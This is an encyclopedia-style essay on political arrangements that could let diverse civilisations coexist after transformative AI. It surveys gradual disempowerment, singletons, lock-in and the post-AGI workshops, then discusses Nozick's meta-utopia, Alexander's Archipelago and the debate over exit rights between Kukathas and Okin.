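# Long-run institutions for coexistence among civilisations after transformative AI

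## The problem of lasting order after transformative AI

Long-run institutions for coexistence are arrangements that would let communities with different values live side by side for centuries or far longer, in a future where artificial intelligence has surpassed human abilities and settlers can reach other planets and stars. The subject draws on political philosophy, game theory and research on the risks of AI. Its proposals lie between a single authority that decides everything and unrestrained competition. Nobody has tried any of them, and the case for each rests on argument, simple models and comparison with history. Much of the writing is in exploratory essays and forum posts.

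Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, predicted that the impact of superhuman AI would exceed that of the industrial revolution within a decade. A community is a group of any size living under its own rules, and its members may be humans, AIs or both. A civilisation is a community large and self-sufficient enough to hold and defend territory, such as a star system or a group of systems.

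### Why today's order may not carry over

In the present order, most states are at peace with their neighbours, and many governments answer, at least in part, to the people they rule. Those governments do so in large part because they need their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this works. A government that lives on taxes has to keep its people productive, which has pushed governments towards public schooling and wider political rights. A government that relies on soldiers and police cannot antagonise the population from which it recruits them, and the recruits can refuse an order. If AI systems did the work, generated the taxable profits and staffed the security forces, elections and courts might continue, but governments would lose these reasons to answer to their people.

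The paper's evidence is partly historical. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison supports the direction of the effect better than its size, since every oil state still employs human guards and officials. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, compared two scenarios on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*AI:AM #4*, 2026). In the first, a North Korean farmer learns that a machine has replaced the country's leader. The farmer's life may get better or worse, but the state still needs somebody to farm. In the second, the leader stays and robots take over the farming and soldiering. Duvenaud would be much more afraid of the second.

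Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage, the idea that even if machines do everything better, people can still earn a living at whatever they do least badly. Duvenaud grants that an economy could lose 99% of its jobs and be fine, because something close to that has already happened in farming, but he doubts that any last niche survives. Employers already turn away people who are only slightly unreliable, and every human surgeon or pilot would look unreliable compared with a machine that has a long record of faultless work. Much of the argument depends on this point and on timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A society that is breaking down might stop paying for the chips and power stations that AI progress requires.

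Growth could upset the balance between states as well as within them. When two economies follow the same exponential path and one has a head start, the leader stays larger by a constant factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) shows that if growth is faster than exponential, a head start alone makes this factor rise over time, without any conquest. Let the size of an economy at time *t* be e^(tⁿ), with *n* greater than 1, and let the leader be ahead by a time *c*. The ratio of the two economies is then e^((t+c)ⁿ − tⁿ). With *n* = 2 and *c* = 1, the leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a toy example, and it leaves out everything that might help the smaller economy, such as copied technology or a coalition against the leader. Differences in growth rates can also shift the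 balance, though more slowly. If the United States had grown by 1.5% a year instead of about 3% between 1950 and 2020, its economy would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

Another problem is that people can copy and design digital minds. Voting relies on nobody being able to manufacture voters. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if digital beings deserve political rights, giving each running copy one vote would hand power to whichever of them copies itself fastest. Even a dictator now depends on a coalition of supporters who may desert, but an army of machines designed to be loyal would remove that check.

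Finally, most of the resources in space are unclaimed. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that built industry off the planet first could far outgrow everyone else without using force. Beyond the solar system, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and that less than a minute of the Sun's output would supply the minimum energy to send a one-kilogram probe towards each at 99% of the speed of light. These are calculations about physical limits, and no one has built such a probe. The subject includes star systems because whoever sends the early probes may settle the distribution of territory for everyone who comes later.

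### Three reference cases

A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, adds in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) that it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. The concept is wider than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that its subjects hardly notice because it enforces only a few background conditions. A moral code would also qualify if it directed behaviour closely enough and its followers favoured one another so consistently that everyone else found it worth joining. However, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies in space lay within reach.

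All singletons can solve coordination problems on the largest scale. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a scramble for space that burns up the common resources, and slow evolutionary pressure towards ways of life that nobody would choose. The drawback is that "all the eggs are in one basket". In a world of many states, rivals overtake a ruinous government, some of its people emigrate, and reformers can copy better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. A good singleton could keep a variety of societies within itself as insurance.

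Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is the long trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This is weak evidence for a forecast on this scale, and he concedes that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make a singleton less likely. His other reason, which fits more closely with the growth arithmetic above, is that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop the rest from catching up.

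Under unrestrained competition, several independent powers exist and nothing above them limits what they do to one another. In his conference notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, the machine-learning researcher Rylan Schaeffer (2025) records the two usual examples of what goes wrong: each party races to colonise as much of the universe as it can, or each builds a huge arsenal to match the others'. Both contests are negative-sum, leaving the parties with less in total than if all had held back. Abundance does not obviously solve this. Duvenaud dismisses the word "post-scarcity", arguing that any surplus lasts only until whoever reproduces or builds factories fastest has absorbed it. The fear is partly of war and waste, and partly that anything that slows growth, such as leisure or care for the weak, will disappear because those who keep it fall behind.

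The remaining case is many parties under limited common institutions. An intermediate institution has limited powers to restrain what communities do to one another, but does not direct how they live. Its main task is to uphold non-interference, the rule that no community may force, harm or covertly steer another. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a similar idea, which it calls liberal pluralism, and lists its weaknesses. The enforcer may have to restrain parties far more capable than itself. If it is strong enough to overrule every community, no community can leave its jurisdiction. Even without coercion, some ways of life may spread through growth or persuasion until little variety remains.

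These worries conflict. A common body that could defeat every challenger would already be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it enforced few rules, while one that could defeat none would leave the parties in open competition. Proposals of this kind need an enforcer with power between these extremes, or a way to make the parties restrain each other, and they need a path there from the present. The survey finds that positive visions in general describe the end state and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing and power is still contested.

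### What it means for an order to last

An arrangement is an equilibrium when no party able to upset it has reason to do so. A desirable arrangement may not be an equilibrium. Suppose ten civilisations agree to leave a rich asteroid belt alone, and any one of them could mine it in secret and outgrow the other nine. All ten may prefer the agreement to a scramble, so it is desirable, but each has a reason to cheat. If telescopes would expose a mine within weeks, and the other nine would respond by cutting off trade worth more than the ore, that reason disappears and the agreement becomes an equilibrium. Two powers that each stay armed because the other does may also be in equilibrium, even if both hate the situation.

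Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change certain values or institutions for a very long time. A ruler would come close to it with an army of copies of one loyal AI, replacing old copies with new ones from the same saved file. The army would keep enforcing the ruler's will despite new inventions, even if the whole population changed its mind. An equilibrium can be much more fragile. The asteroid treaty, for example, would collapse if someone found a cheap way to hide a mine.

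Definitions of lock-in vary, and *What is lock-in?* compares several. A broad one counts any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time, including welcome ones such as a permanent ban on slavery. Under a narrow one from the physicist Jess Riedel, the values of a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across almost all mental work) are locked in if they do not change. How long any such state could last is uncertain. Holden Karnofsky has argued that transformative AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he singled out this claim as one of the weakest in his case and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Some writers are unsure which values deserve to last, so they aim first for an interim state that keeps choices open, which they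 call viatopia.

### The workshops on civilisational equilibria

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, stated that no one had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence it described. Four of its six co-authors, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and David Duvenaud, later organised the first Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop, held on 14 July 2025 during ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The main question in their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, was which positive equilibria, "if any", are stable. The announcement also asked whether giving each person a faithful AI would be enough to solve global coordination problems, and whether idiosyncratic values can survive once populations grow to the limit of their resources.

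In his keynote at the post-AGI workshop, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with agents that want only to replicate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes the two shorter talks that disagreed most directly that day. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued from history that technological competition sometimes pushes states to protect their own citizens less. Liam Patell replied with evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread when successful ones multiply, and argued that an equilibrium that preserves welfare can exist, for example when only two states compete. This two-state case is a counterexample to the claim that competition always erodes welfare, but it is less reassuring about a future with many civilisations.

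A month later, in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that still no one had proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. He thought the best plan on offer was to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He did not think doom was obvious. He wished that he and his colleagues had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, and he worried that holding a workshop would suggest that experts had the problem under control.

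The second meeting took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, it was about what comes next, assuming that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it. The second assumption sets aside the possibility that AI systems seize power outright, so any order worked out on that basis holds only if somebody solves that problem first.

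The announcement of the third workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (Berkeley, 23 and 24 May 2026), raised the question of whether any equilibria preserve human values that are not competitive. The programme moved towards particular proposals, with planned talks by Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future", David Dalrymple on "The Flourishing Coalition" and Seb Krier on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale" (settling conflicts through very large numbers of cheap private deals).

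Published results are scarce. In early November 2026 the newest item on Duvenaud's page at the forum LessWrong was still the announcement. The closest thing to a report is his interview with The Cognitive Revolution in the week of 22 June, where the host mentioned some equilibria that "his workshop sketched out" but didn't say which meeting he meant. In the one Duvenaud described, Earth becomes a protected slow zone. Machines with vast computing power wait for humans to want something, and are not allowed to work out how to influence them. He said that people who think the idea through end up with a long list of bans: limits on the number of children, no private building of AIs, and no AI working too hard on human culture. Research and new companies would also have to be banned from the first day, because either could set off runaway growth again. Duvenaud wants researchers to measure how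 much intellectual activity a society must give up for each extra year of life roughly as it is now, and he expects it to be a lot.

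## Many communities under one common framework

Duvenaud's slow zone starts with one way of life and derives a list of bans from it. An older approach lets people choose how to live and sets rules only for what communities may do to one another and to members who want to leave. It comes from the last part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a work of political philosophy better known for defending a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force and theft and enforce their contracts. Nozick used the term *meta-utopia* for a common framework within which many communities try out their own ideals. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) argues that this idea has become the nearest thing to a consensus about good futures after AGI among alignment researchers and the communities around them, and he counts viatopia among its descendants.

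### Imagined worlds and the freedom to leave them

Nozick starts from the problem that utopia should be the best possible world for each of its inhabitants, but the world that is best for one person will not be best for another. He therefore asks the reader to imagine any world to live in, including its other inhabitants, and to suppose that it comes into existence. Every rational inhabitant then has the same power to create worlds, and can either stay or imagine a different world and move there. The original world continues without those who leave.

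He calls a world an association if all its inhabitants are free to leave in this way, and an "east-berlin" if some of them may not leave. An association is stable if no member can imagine another that they would rather join and believe would last under the same rules. A stable association is, in this restricted sense, the best world for everyone in it by their own standards.

The freedom to leave limits what any member can demand. An association whose founder rules as absolute monarch and lives off the other members is unstable, because they would be better off in the same association without the monarch and would move there. The same is true if a clique of two or three lives off the others. A stable association therefore contains no smaller group whose members would all do better by themselves. A closely related idea in game theory is the core, the set of ways of dividing the gains that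 no group can improve on for all its members by breaking away.

Nozick gives no numerical example, but a small one shows how the condition works. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe can each produce 2 units of goods alone. Ana and Ben together produce 10, Ana and Chloe 8, Ben and Chloe 6, and all three 14. If Ana founds the community and claims 10, she leaves 4 for Ben and Chloe, who could produce 6 without her, so they would leave. She can claim at most 8, her marginal contribution, which is the 14 that all three produce minus the 6 that Ben and Chloe could produce without her. By the same calculation, Ben can claim at most 6 and Chloe at most 4. If Ana gets 7, Ben 4 and Chloe 3, no one can gain by leaving, either alone or with one other person. A split of 6, 5 and 3 is also stable.

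Nozick goes further and concludes that everyone in a stable association receives exactly their marginal contribution. He reasons that a person can imagine any number of rival associations, which would bid for new members as firms bid for workers. He calls the argument intuitive and offers no proof. It has a gap, because the three marginal contributions in the example add up to 18 and there are only 14 units to share. The upper limit on each person's demand is therefore the safer result.

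There may also be no stable association at all. Suppose instead that any two of the three produce 10, and all three together only 12. If all three share equally, each gets 4, and any two would gain by leaving together. If Ana and Ben do so and take 5 each, Chloe can offer Ben 6 and keep 4, which is better than the 2 she has alone. Ana, now alone, can then offer Chloe more than 4, and the switching can continue indefinitely. Nozick gave his own version of the problem, in which a community of *n* people enjoys a total benefit of *n*² and shares it equally. Each member gets *n*, so everybody always wants to move somewhere larger. He thought the prospects were better when a person benefits from company without making the others worse off, as is often the case. That makes stable associations more likely, but it does not prove that they exist.

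Members of an association need not divide things by contribution. They can share equally if everyone accepts that, and a dissenter can move to a world of people who accept some other principle. The model would fail if a would-be tyrant could imagine subjects who want nothing more than to be slaves. Nozick therefore forbids anyone to describe the inhabitants in a way that lets the describer know they will want to stay, whether this follows by logic or through the causes that shaped them.

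### What changes in the real world

Real communities replace the imagined worlds, and Nozick lists four ways the real situation is worse. People cannot create the companions they want, so a community someone hopes for may never find enough members. Communities interfere with one another, which leads to disputes and creates a need for defence and diplomacy. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them leaving.

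Transformative AI could change the first of these, since a founder might be able to create like-minded digital companions. But that would bring back the trick that Nozick had to forbid. Ramsahoye describes the same danger for states. A state with AI that can design minds could keep its citizens without a wall, by manufacturing citizens who have no wish to leave.

The differences also weaken the link between staying and being content. In the model, people stay only if they can imagine nothing better. In reality, they may stay because moving is too expensive or because someone will stop them. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, a close reconstruction of the argument, concludes that a lasting community counts as a utopia for its members only if it would last without coercion or moving costs. He also finds that the test depends only on who is present and what they want now, not on how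 the community became stable, so a community could pass by killing its dissatisfied members or brainwashing them. To rule this out, the framework needs rights that the model does not supply.

Coming close to the model is also not obviously better than staying far from it. Nozick warns that when some of the ideal conditions are out of reach, satisfying the rest may do more harm than good. For example, a community might open its borders without having any protection against invasion. He says his further arguments support the framework over alternatives more distant from the model, but do not prove that it is better.

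The central authority would mainly prevent communities from invading one another or seizing people and property. It would also judge conflicts that the parties cannot settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick admits that even these few tasks raise difficulties. A member may have trained at the community's expense after promising to work there, or may want to leave just after committing a crime, and somebody has to make sure that children learn about the alternatives to their own community. As for who controls an authority strong enough to do all this, he says he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. This is a large omission for an authority that might have to police star systems.

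Nozick lets communities impose strict rules that a nation may not. A small communist settlement may refuse to let members opt out of equal sharing, and a religious one may ban books. He explains the difference partly by ownership, since members of a small community can hold its land jointly, and partly by scale. Members of a face-to-face community cannot avoid seeing neighbours who break its rules, while citizens of a nation need never meet the people whose habits offend them. By this reasoning, a civilisation that fills a star system would be much more like a nation, so the wide freedom he gives to communities may not extend to the largest parties in long-run proposals.

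### Archipelago and the powers of UniGov

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a more detailed list of powers. His scheme resembles Nozick's framework, but in an earlier version of the essay he recalls inventing it three years before for an online role-playing game, unaware of Nozick's. Players in a previous game had shared one world, and nobody could explain why those with mile-long starships had not conquered those who still jousted on horseback. His solution was a world government that held each homeland at the level of technology its founders had chosen and kept everyone else out.

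In the published essay, a wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any like-minded group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives start towns that ban sexual deviancy, libertarians start towns with no business regulation, and people who want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Most colonies have a charter that states their ideals and system of government, and they invite only people who agree with it. The wizard then creates a united government, UniGov, whose powers grow as problems appear.

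UniGov bans war, and every community contributes to a common military whose only job at first is to defeat invaders. The military also enforces a rule on spillovers. If one community's carbon emissions threaten another, for example, UniGov makes it stop. UniGov also prevents what Alexander calls memetic contamination by letting each community decide how much outside information it receives and forbidding anyone to force more on it. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and if a community puts any pressure on them to stay, UniGov destroys its city.

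Children get further protection, because a child may be too young or too frightened to ask for the ticket. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and every child has to take a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to leave. A neutral capital accepts anybody, and any group with enough supporters gets a ship to settle new land. UniGov may also put extra taxes on people who raise their children in a community with high taxes and good schools and then move away to avoid paying for other children's schooling.

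| Matter | Nozick's central authority | UniGov in Alexander's essay |
|---|---|---|
| War | Stops invasion and seizure; form of the force left open | Bans war and commands a common military |
| Disputes | Judges those that the parties cannot settle peacefully | No general court; acts against particular harms |
| Pollution and other spillovers | No separate power | Orders the source to stop, by force if necessary |
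| Unwanted information | No stated power | Enforces each community's own limit on contact |
| Leaving | Enforces the right, subject to unsettled questions about debts and crimes | Also pays for the journey and punishes any pressure to stay |
| Children | Must somehow ensure that they know the alternatives | Regulates their upbringing and teaches a compulsory class |
| New communities | Anyone may start one | Also supplies a ship, and runs a capital open to all |
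| Money | May not force one community to subsidise another | Collects taxes and may penalise opportunistic moves |

Much of what UniGov adds addresses gaps between Nozick's model and reality. The free ticket reduces the cost of moving, and the class tells people about alternatives that their community may hide. Nozick would object to some of this, at least for adults, because he rejects as paternalistic both compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for people who want to join a new community. If people fear that a community will change, he would leave it to them to negotiate a contract when they join, with compensation that could pay for leaving.

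Alexander also gives a reason to keep the central government small. People try to capture a state because it can enrich them at others' expense, so a state without that power is hardly worth capturing. The argument applies better to taxes and subsidies than to weapons. A military that can defeat any community is worth capturing in itself, and it makes UniGov look like a singleton. Alexander does not say what would stop UniGov from abusing its position. He simply stipulates that the inhabitants are all extremely patriotic about the Archipelago because it allows them to remain different. Later proposals try to divide central power, for instance among the members of a federation of worlds.

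### The argument from diversity

Stripped of islands and imagined worlds, the case for such a framework has four premises:

1. People differ in what they value and in how much weight they give to the values they share.
2. No single society would be best for all of them.
3. Nobody can design the best societies in advance, so people have to find them by experiment.
4. People are able to choose among the results.

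If all four hold, a framework that lets many communities form and lets people move between them will serve people better than any single society could.

To support the first premise, Nozick lists some forty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Bobby Fischer and the reader's own parents, and challenges the reader to describe one society that would be best for all of them. This is hard to dispute as evidence that people now alive differ. But Bader points out that the framework does not treat variety as good in itself. If everyone came to want the same kind of community, one kind would be right for everyone. The premise therefore depends on what people want, which may change over a very long time through persuasion or the design of new minds.

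The second premise does not follow from the first. Nozick himself considers the possibility that the best lives for different people vary but are similar enough for one kind of community to accommodate them all. A big, tolerant city with room for both the monk and the film star might be such a community. He responds mostly by asking whether this single society would be urban or agricultural, whether it would have marriage or private property, and how much religion would matter in it.

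Alexander argues that some people want surroundings that no individual can secure alone. A cigarette billboard forces nobody to smoke, but if it leads more people to smoke, telling them that smoking is their own choice does not remove the harm. Alexander himself could not keep to his diet while colleagues kept bringing in free doughnuts. A city that tolerates the billboard cannot also spare people the sight of it, so those who want to live without billboards need a place with its own rules. Separate communities can therefore provide something that tolerance cannot, though the argument does not establish how separate they must be. For now, Alexander advises building subcultures, largely on the internet, which need no territory.

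On the third premise, Nozick contrasts two ways of finding a good society. With a design device, people work out the best society and then build it. He compares utopian planners who do this to cavemen meeting to settle the best society for all time. With a filter device, people generate many candidates and remove the bad ones, so they need only know what to reject. The framework filters communities by letting people try them out, then leave or modify those they dislike. As the surviving communities improve, people become harder to please, and new proposals start from a better base. People can also return to a rejected idea when conditions change, which biological evolution cannot easily do.

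Nozick insists that people must actually try out the candidate communities, not merely simulate them on a computer. Far better computers might weaken that point, though a simulation detailed enough to settle the matter might have to contain minds that live in the community, which would be another way of trying it out. A more serious worry is that the filter might not select the communities people like. When people move freely, a growing community is probably one they like, but if it can grow by copying its members, its size is no longer much evidence of anyone's choice.

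Even if experimenting with different communities works, that is no particular reason to give the central authority only minimal powers. Nozick concedes that other filters are possible, and that a government might get more experiments by taxing people who refuse to innovate. He accepts that his framework leaves people free to stagnate. Bader adds that Nozick never meant his argument to depend on filters alone, and that he makes the case for them to show readers who still believe in one best society that they too should want many communities until they have found it.

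The fourth premise has the weakest support, and some of the evidence against it comes from Alexander. He notes that Americans can drive to another state, and that Canada is next door, shares their language and has policies many of them prefer, yet hardly anyone moves for political reasons. These are casual observations about one rich country, and people under real oppression do leave, as he notes of the Jews who left Eastern Europe for America. Still, his observations suggest that property, friends, family and jobs keep people in places they would not have chosen, even when no one forbids them to leave. The Archipelago also has empty land, which Earth lacks. Settling space might provide it, but the distances would make each move far more expensive.

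Bader lists further reasons why people may be stuck in a community that is not the best for them. They may be unable to coordinate a joint departure, wrongly believe that a better community would collapse, or lack the willpower to leave. In each case a government with more than minimal powers might do better, for instance by paying for the move. Forcing someone to stay might also satisfy more people overall, if a community that many people love would fail without that person. Someone who defends the framework only by its good results has no firm answer to this, and needs a right to leave that does not depend on results.

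### Whether the framework is neutral

Supporters present the framework as common ground for people who disagree about everything else. Critics object that a framework which permits only voluntary communities is not neutral, because it favours people who think individuals should choose how to live over those who think everybody has a duty to live in one particular way. Bader quotes Mark Fowler, who criticises Nozick's theory in *Stability and Utopia*, as saying that, as the communities see it, "the minimal state is forcing its ideals on them".

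Nozick had partly conceded the point. He distinguishes existential utopians, who want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it, from missionaries, who hope to persuade everyone, and imperialists, who would use force. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly, and missionaries can support it too because they want sincere converts. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

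Bader gives the fullest reply. The framework outlaws only imperialist behaviour, although critics often say that it outlaws imperialist communities. If two groups with different scriptures each want the whole world to live by theirs, no arrangement can satisfy both. But each can live by its own scripture at home, under strict laws, with members who would not rather be anywhere else. Preferences about one's own community are the largest set of preferences that an arrangement could in principle satisfy for everybody at once, whatever those preferences turn out to be. Bader argues that if utopia has to be the best world for each person, it can take account only of these preferences. On this view, the ban on conquest follows from the meaning of utopia, without any appeal to liberal morality.

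The reply rebuts the charge that illiberal communities have no place in the framework. It does not make the framework neutral in every respect, and Bader grants that any common framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer another. Believers who think their neighbours are leading children to damnation will not accept that their objection is a mere preference about other people's affairs, which an arrangement may disregard because it conflicts with someone else's preference. They think the dispute is about whose beliefs are true, and under the framework nobody may use force to act on the answer.

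At this point a defender can stop claiming complete neutrality and say that the rule is right. In an earlier chapter Nozick argues that a prohibition is not unfair merely because it burdens some people more than others, if there is an independent reason for it. A ban on rape is not biased against men, even if only men would break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held much later, in 2001, that a society may compel its members to follow only the "ethics of respect", a set of rights against certain kinds of treatment. This position is defensible, but it is a moral one, and an imperialist has no reason to accept it as common ground.

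UniGov is less neutral than Nozick's central authority because it does more to ensure that people can actually choose how to live. Children in a closed religious community learn in its compulsory class that other ways of life are open to them, and some parents would see this as an attack on what they came to build. Alexander himself sees the Archipelago as a liberal utopia, though he says libertarians and conservatives could each see their own in it. To him, it applies to whole communities the tolerance that liberals already show to individuals.

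One rule would also have to stay fixed, though everything else could change. Nozick considers whether people might ever replace the framework with one that forces a way of life on everybody, and answers that "the framework should be fixed as voluntary". He accepts that this limit is rigid, but thinks it tolerable because it leaves so much open. He would still let individuals sign away their own freedom, even by selling themselves into slavery. If everyone did so, the framework would stop working until their children came of age.

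## The right to leave, and those who cannot use it

In Nozick's framework and in Alexander's Archipelago, the main remedy for people whose community treats them badly is to leave. Non-interference between communities does not by itself protect people from their own community, and it may keep out others who would help. Their safety depends on what leaving requires.

### Five components of exit

Exit is a member's real ability to leave a community for another or to found a new one. It has five components:

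1. Permission: nobody holds members by force or punishes them for going.
2. Knowledge: they know that other communities exist and have honest information about them.
3. Means: they can afford and survive the journey, and have the skills to live at the other end.
4. Admission: a tolerable community will take them in, or there is free territory where they can start one.
5. Capacity to want: they can judge their own situation and, if it is bad, form a wish to leave and act on it.

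The list resembles one by the political theorist William Galston. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association*, he requires that people be aware of alternatives, able to assess them, free from brainwashing, and fit to take part in another way of life. Admission also matters, because anyone who leaves one state ends up under another, which must be willing to accept them.

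If any component of the right to leave is missing, the others may be of little use. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, imagine a woman called Meliha in a closed community where women have no rights except the right to leave. She hates her life and thinks it unjust, but she stays because she has never heard of anywhere else. If she did learn of other places, she would probably die on the way, and if she survived she would have none of the skills she needed there. Even if someone also gave her transport and training, she would still need a community to admit her, and each one might refuse for reasons of its own. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how an association could shun one family, and then any white neighbour who refused to join in, until the family had nowhere to turn, although everyone had only exercised the ordinary freedom to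 choose their company. Finally, Meliha's upbringing might have left her unable to imagine disobeying, in which case permission to leave and free transport would not help her.

The right to leave also protects people who never use it, but it protects them less the more they would lose by leaving. In the earlier example, Ana had to let Ben and Chloe keep the 6 units they could produce without her. If the pair would lose 4 units by leaving, she would only have to let them keep 2, and could claim 12. If they did not know they could leave, she could take everything beyond what kept them alive and working.

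### Kukathas and Okin

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas treats permission to leave as enough. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a collection of communities that tolerate one another, with no single authority in control. A community may not coerce people who want to leave, but outsiders must not otherwise interfere with it. Fagan quotes him in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (2006) as calling exit "the individual's only fundamental right".

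Kukathas reasons from conscience, which he considers the most important human motive. A society respects conscience, he argues, by not forcing people to live against it. Some people reject equality or see no value in autonomy, the habit of choosing one's life after weighing the alternatives, so a state that enforces these values on them violates their conscience. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts this with the view of Will Kymlicka, another theorist of minority rights. Kymlicka holds that toleration serves individual autonomy, so it does not extend to a group that denies girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration itself as the basic principle, which no deeper value can override.

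He accepts some hard consequences. He counts as free a woman called Fatima, who is content as a wife and mother in her village, even if she does not know that she could leave. He also concedes that his order would allow genital mutilation and leave children at the mercy of their groups. He finds this troubling, but he is more worried by a state with the authority to decide what is right for people who disagree about it.

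The philosopher Susan Okin, in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), answers that Kukathas overlooks who holds power inside the group. When he argues against special support for minorities, he points out that a group's elites and masses have different interests. Okin asks why this difference stops mattering when the question is whether to leave the group alone. Most cultures are especially concerned with marriage, divorce, children and inheritance, so their rules fall hardest on women, and mostly at home, where outsiders cannot see. A woman may follow these rules because she has no power to refuse, or because she has learned since birth that she is worth less.

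Okin's test case is coerced marriage. Kukathas would have the state annul such a marriage if somebody appealed to it, but a family has many ways to stop a daughter from appealing. Okin describes an immigrant from rural Iraq who asked the police in an American town in 1996 to find his missing daughter. He told them he had married off her and her sister, aged thirteen and fourteen, to two friends in their late twenties, and was greatly surprised when they arrested him. If he had not gone to the police himself, the marriages would probably never have been discovered.

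Okin returned to the subject in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), calling in its subtitle for "realistic rights of exit". Cannold, in *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, repeats one of Okin's examples, a 17-year-old student whose parents had planned a marriage that would stop her from finishing school. The girl said the plan tormented her, but when a teacher suggested resisting, she replied that her religion required her to think of her parents first. Fagan cites Sawitri Saharso's research on married Hindustani women in the Netherlands. They had the same legal right to divorce as anyone else, but a woman who left a violent husband could expect to lose her community and bring disgrace on the family she might return to. For some, marriage was so central to their identity that leaving was almost unthinkable.

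These are individual cases and one community's circumstances, so they cannot establish how common the problem is, but they do show that a legal right to leave is not always a way out. They also suggest that, in general, the poor schooling, dependence and isolation that make people easy to mistreat also take away the knowledge and means they need to leave, and their capacity to want to.

In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas grants that toleration of cultural communities is in tension with feminism. To the complaint that members must give up too much to leave, he replies that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's wages gives her more to lose by quitting, and nobody thinks that wrong. The comparison fails for the worst cases, because a raise makes staying better without changing the worker's other options, while a community that withholds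 schooling makes every other option worse.

Kukathas also argues that the majority has a conscience and may sincerely believe that dissenters are wrong. Baccarini and Perhat ask why, if conscience entitles the majority to keep members too ignorant to leave, it does not also entitle the majority to lock them in, or to invade a neighbour whose habits it finds sinful. Kukathas needs a reason beyond conscience to permit the first but not the other two.

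His distrust of the people who would intervene is a better defence. Outsiders often misread what they see. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves to school, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as subordination. If mistakes like this are common, outsiders with a mandate to free people could do more harm than the communities they enter. The dispute then depends on which harm is greater, and both sides offer mostly examples as evidence.

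The philosopher Michael Otsuka tries to combine an archipelago with real exit. He would allow even a theocracy, provided that it taught its young people enough to choose another society and live well there. Baccarini and Perhat object that its leaders would have a strong incentive to break this rule, since educated members might leave or change the community from within. Somebody would have to enforce the rule, and Baccarini and Perhat conclude that a liberal constitutional state would do this better. If so, a common institution that guarantees all five components needs far more power inside communities than one that only keeps their borders open.

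### Minds and places without a way out

Children who grow up in isolation lack knowledge of other communities, and often the skills to live in them. So far isolation has seldom been complete. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, but those children could still meet other Americans. In a sealed space habitat with AI teachers, the founders could control everything a child heard. Young children cannot use a right to leave in any case, so it matters more whether they will have one as adults. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the right to an "open future". A compulsory class like UniGov's would teach children about other communities, but not how to earn a living in them.

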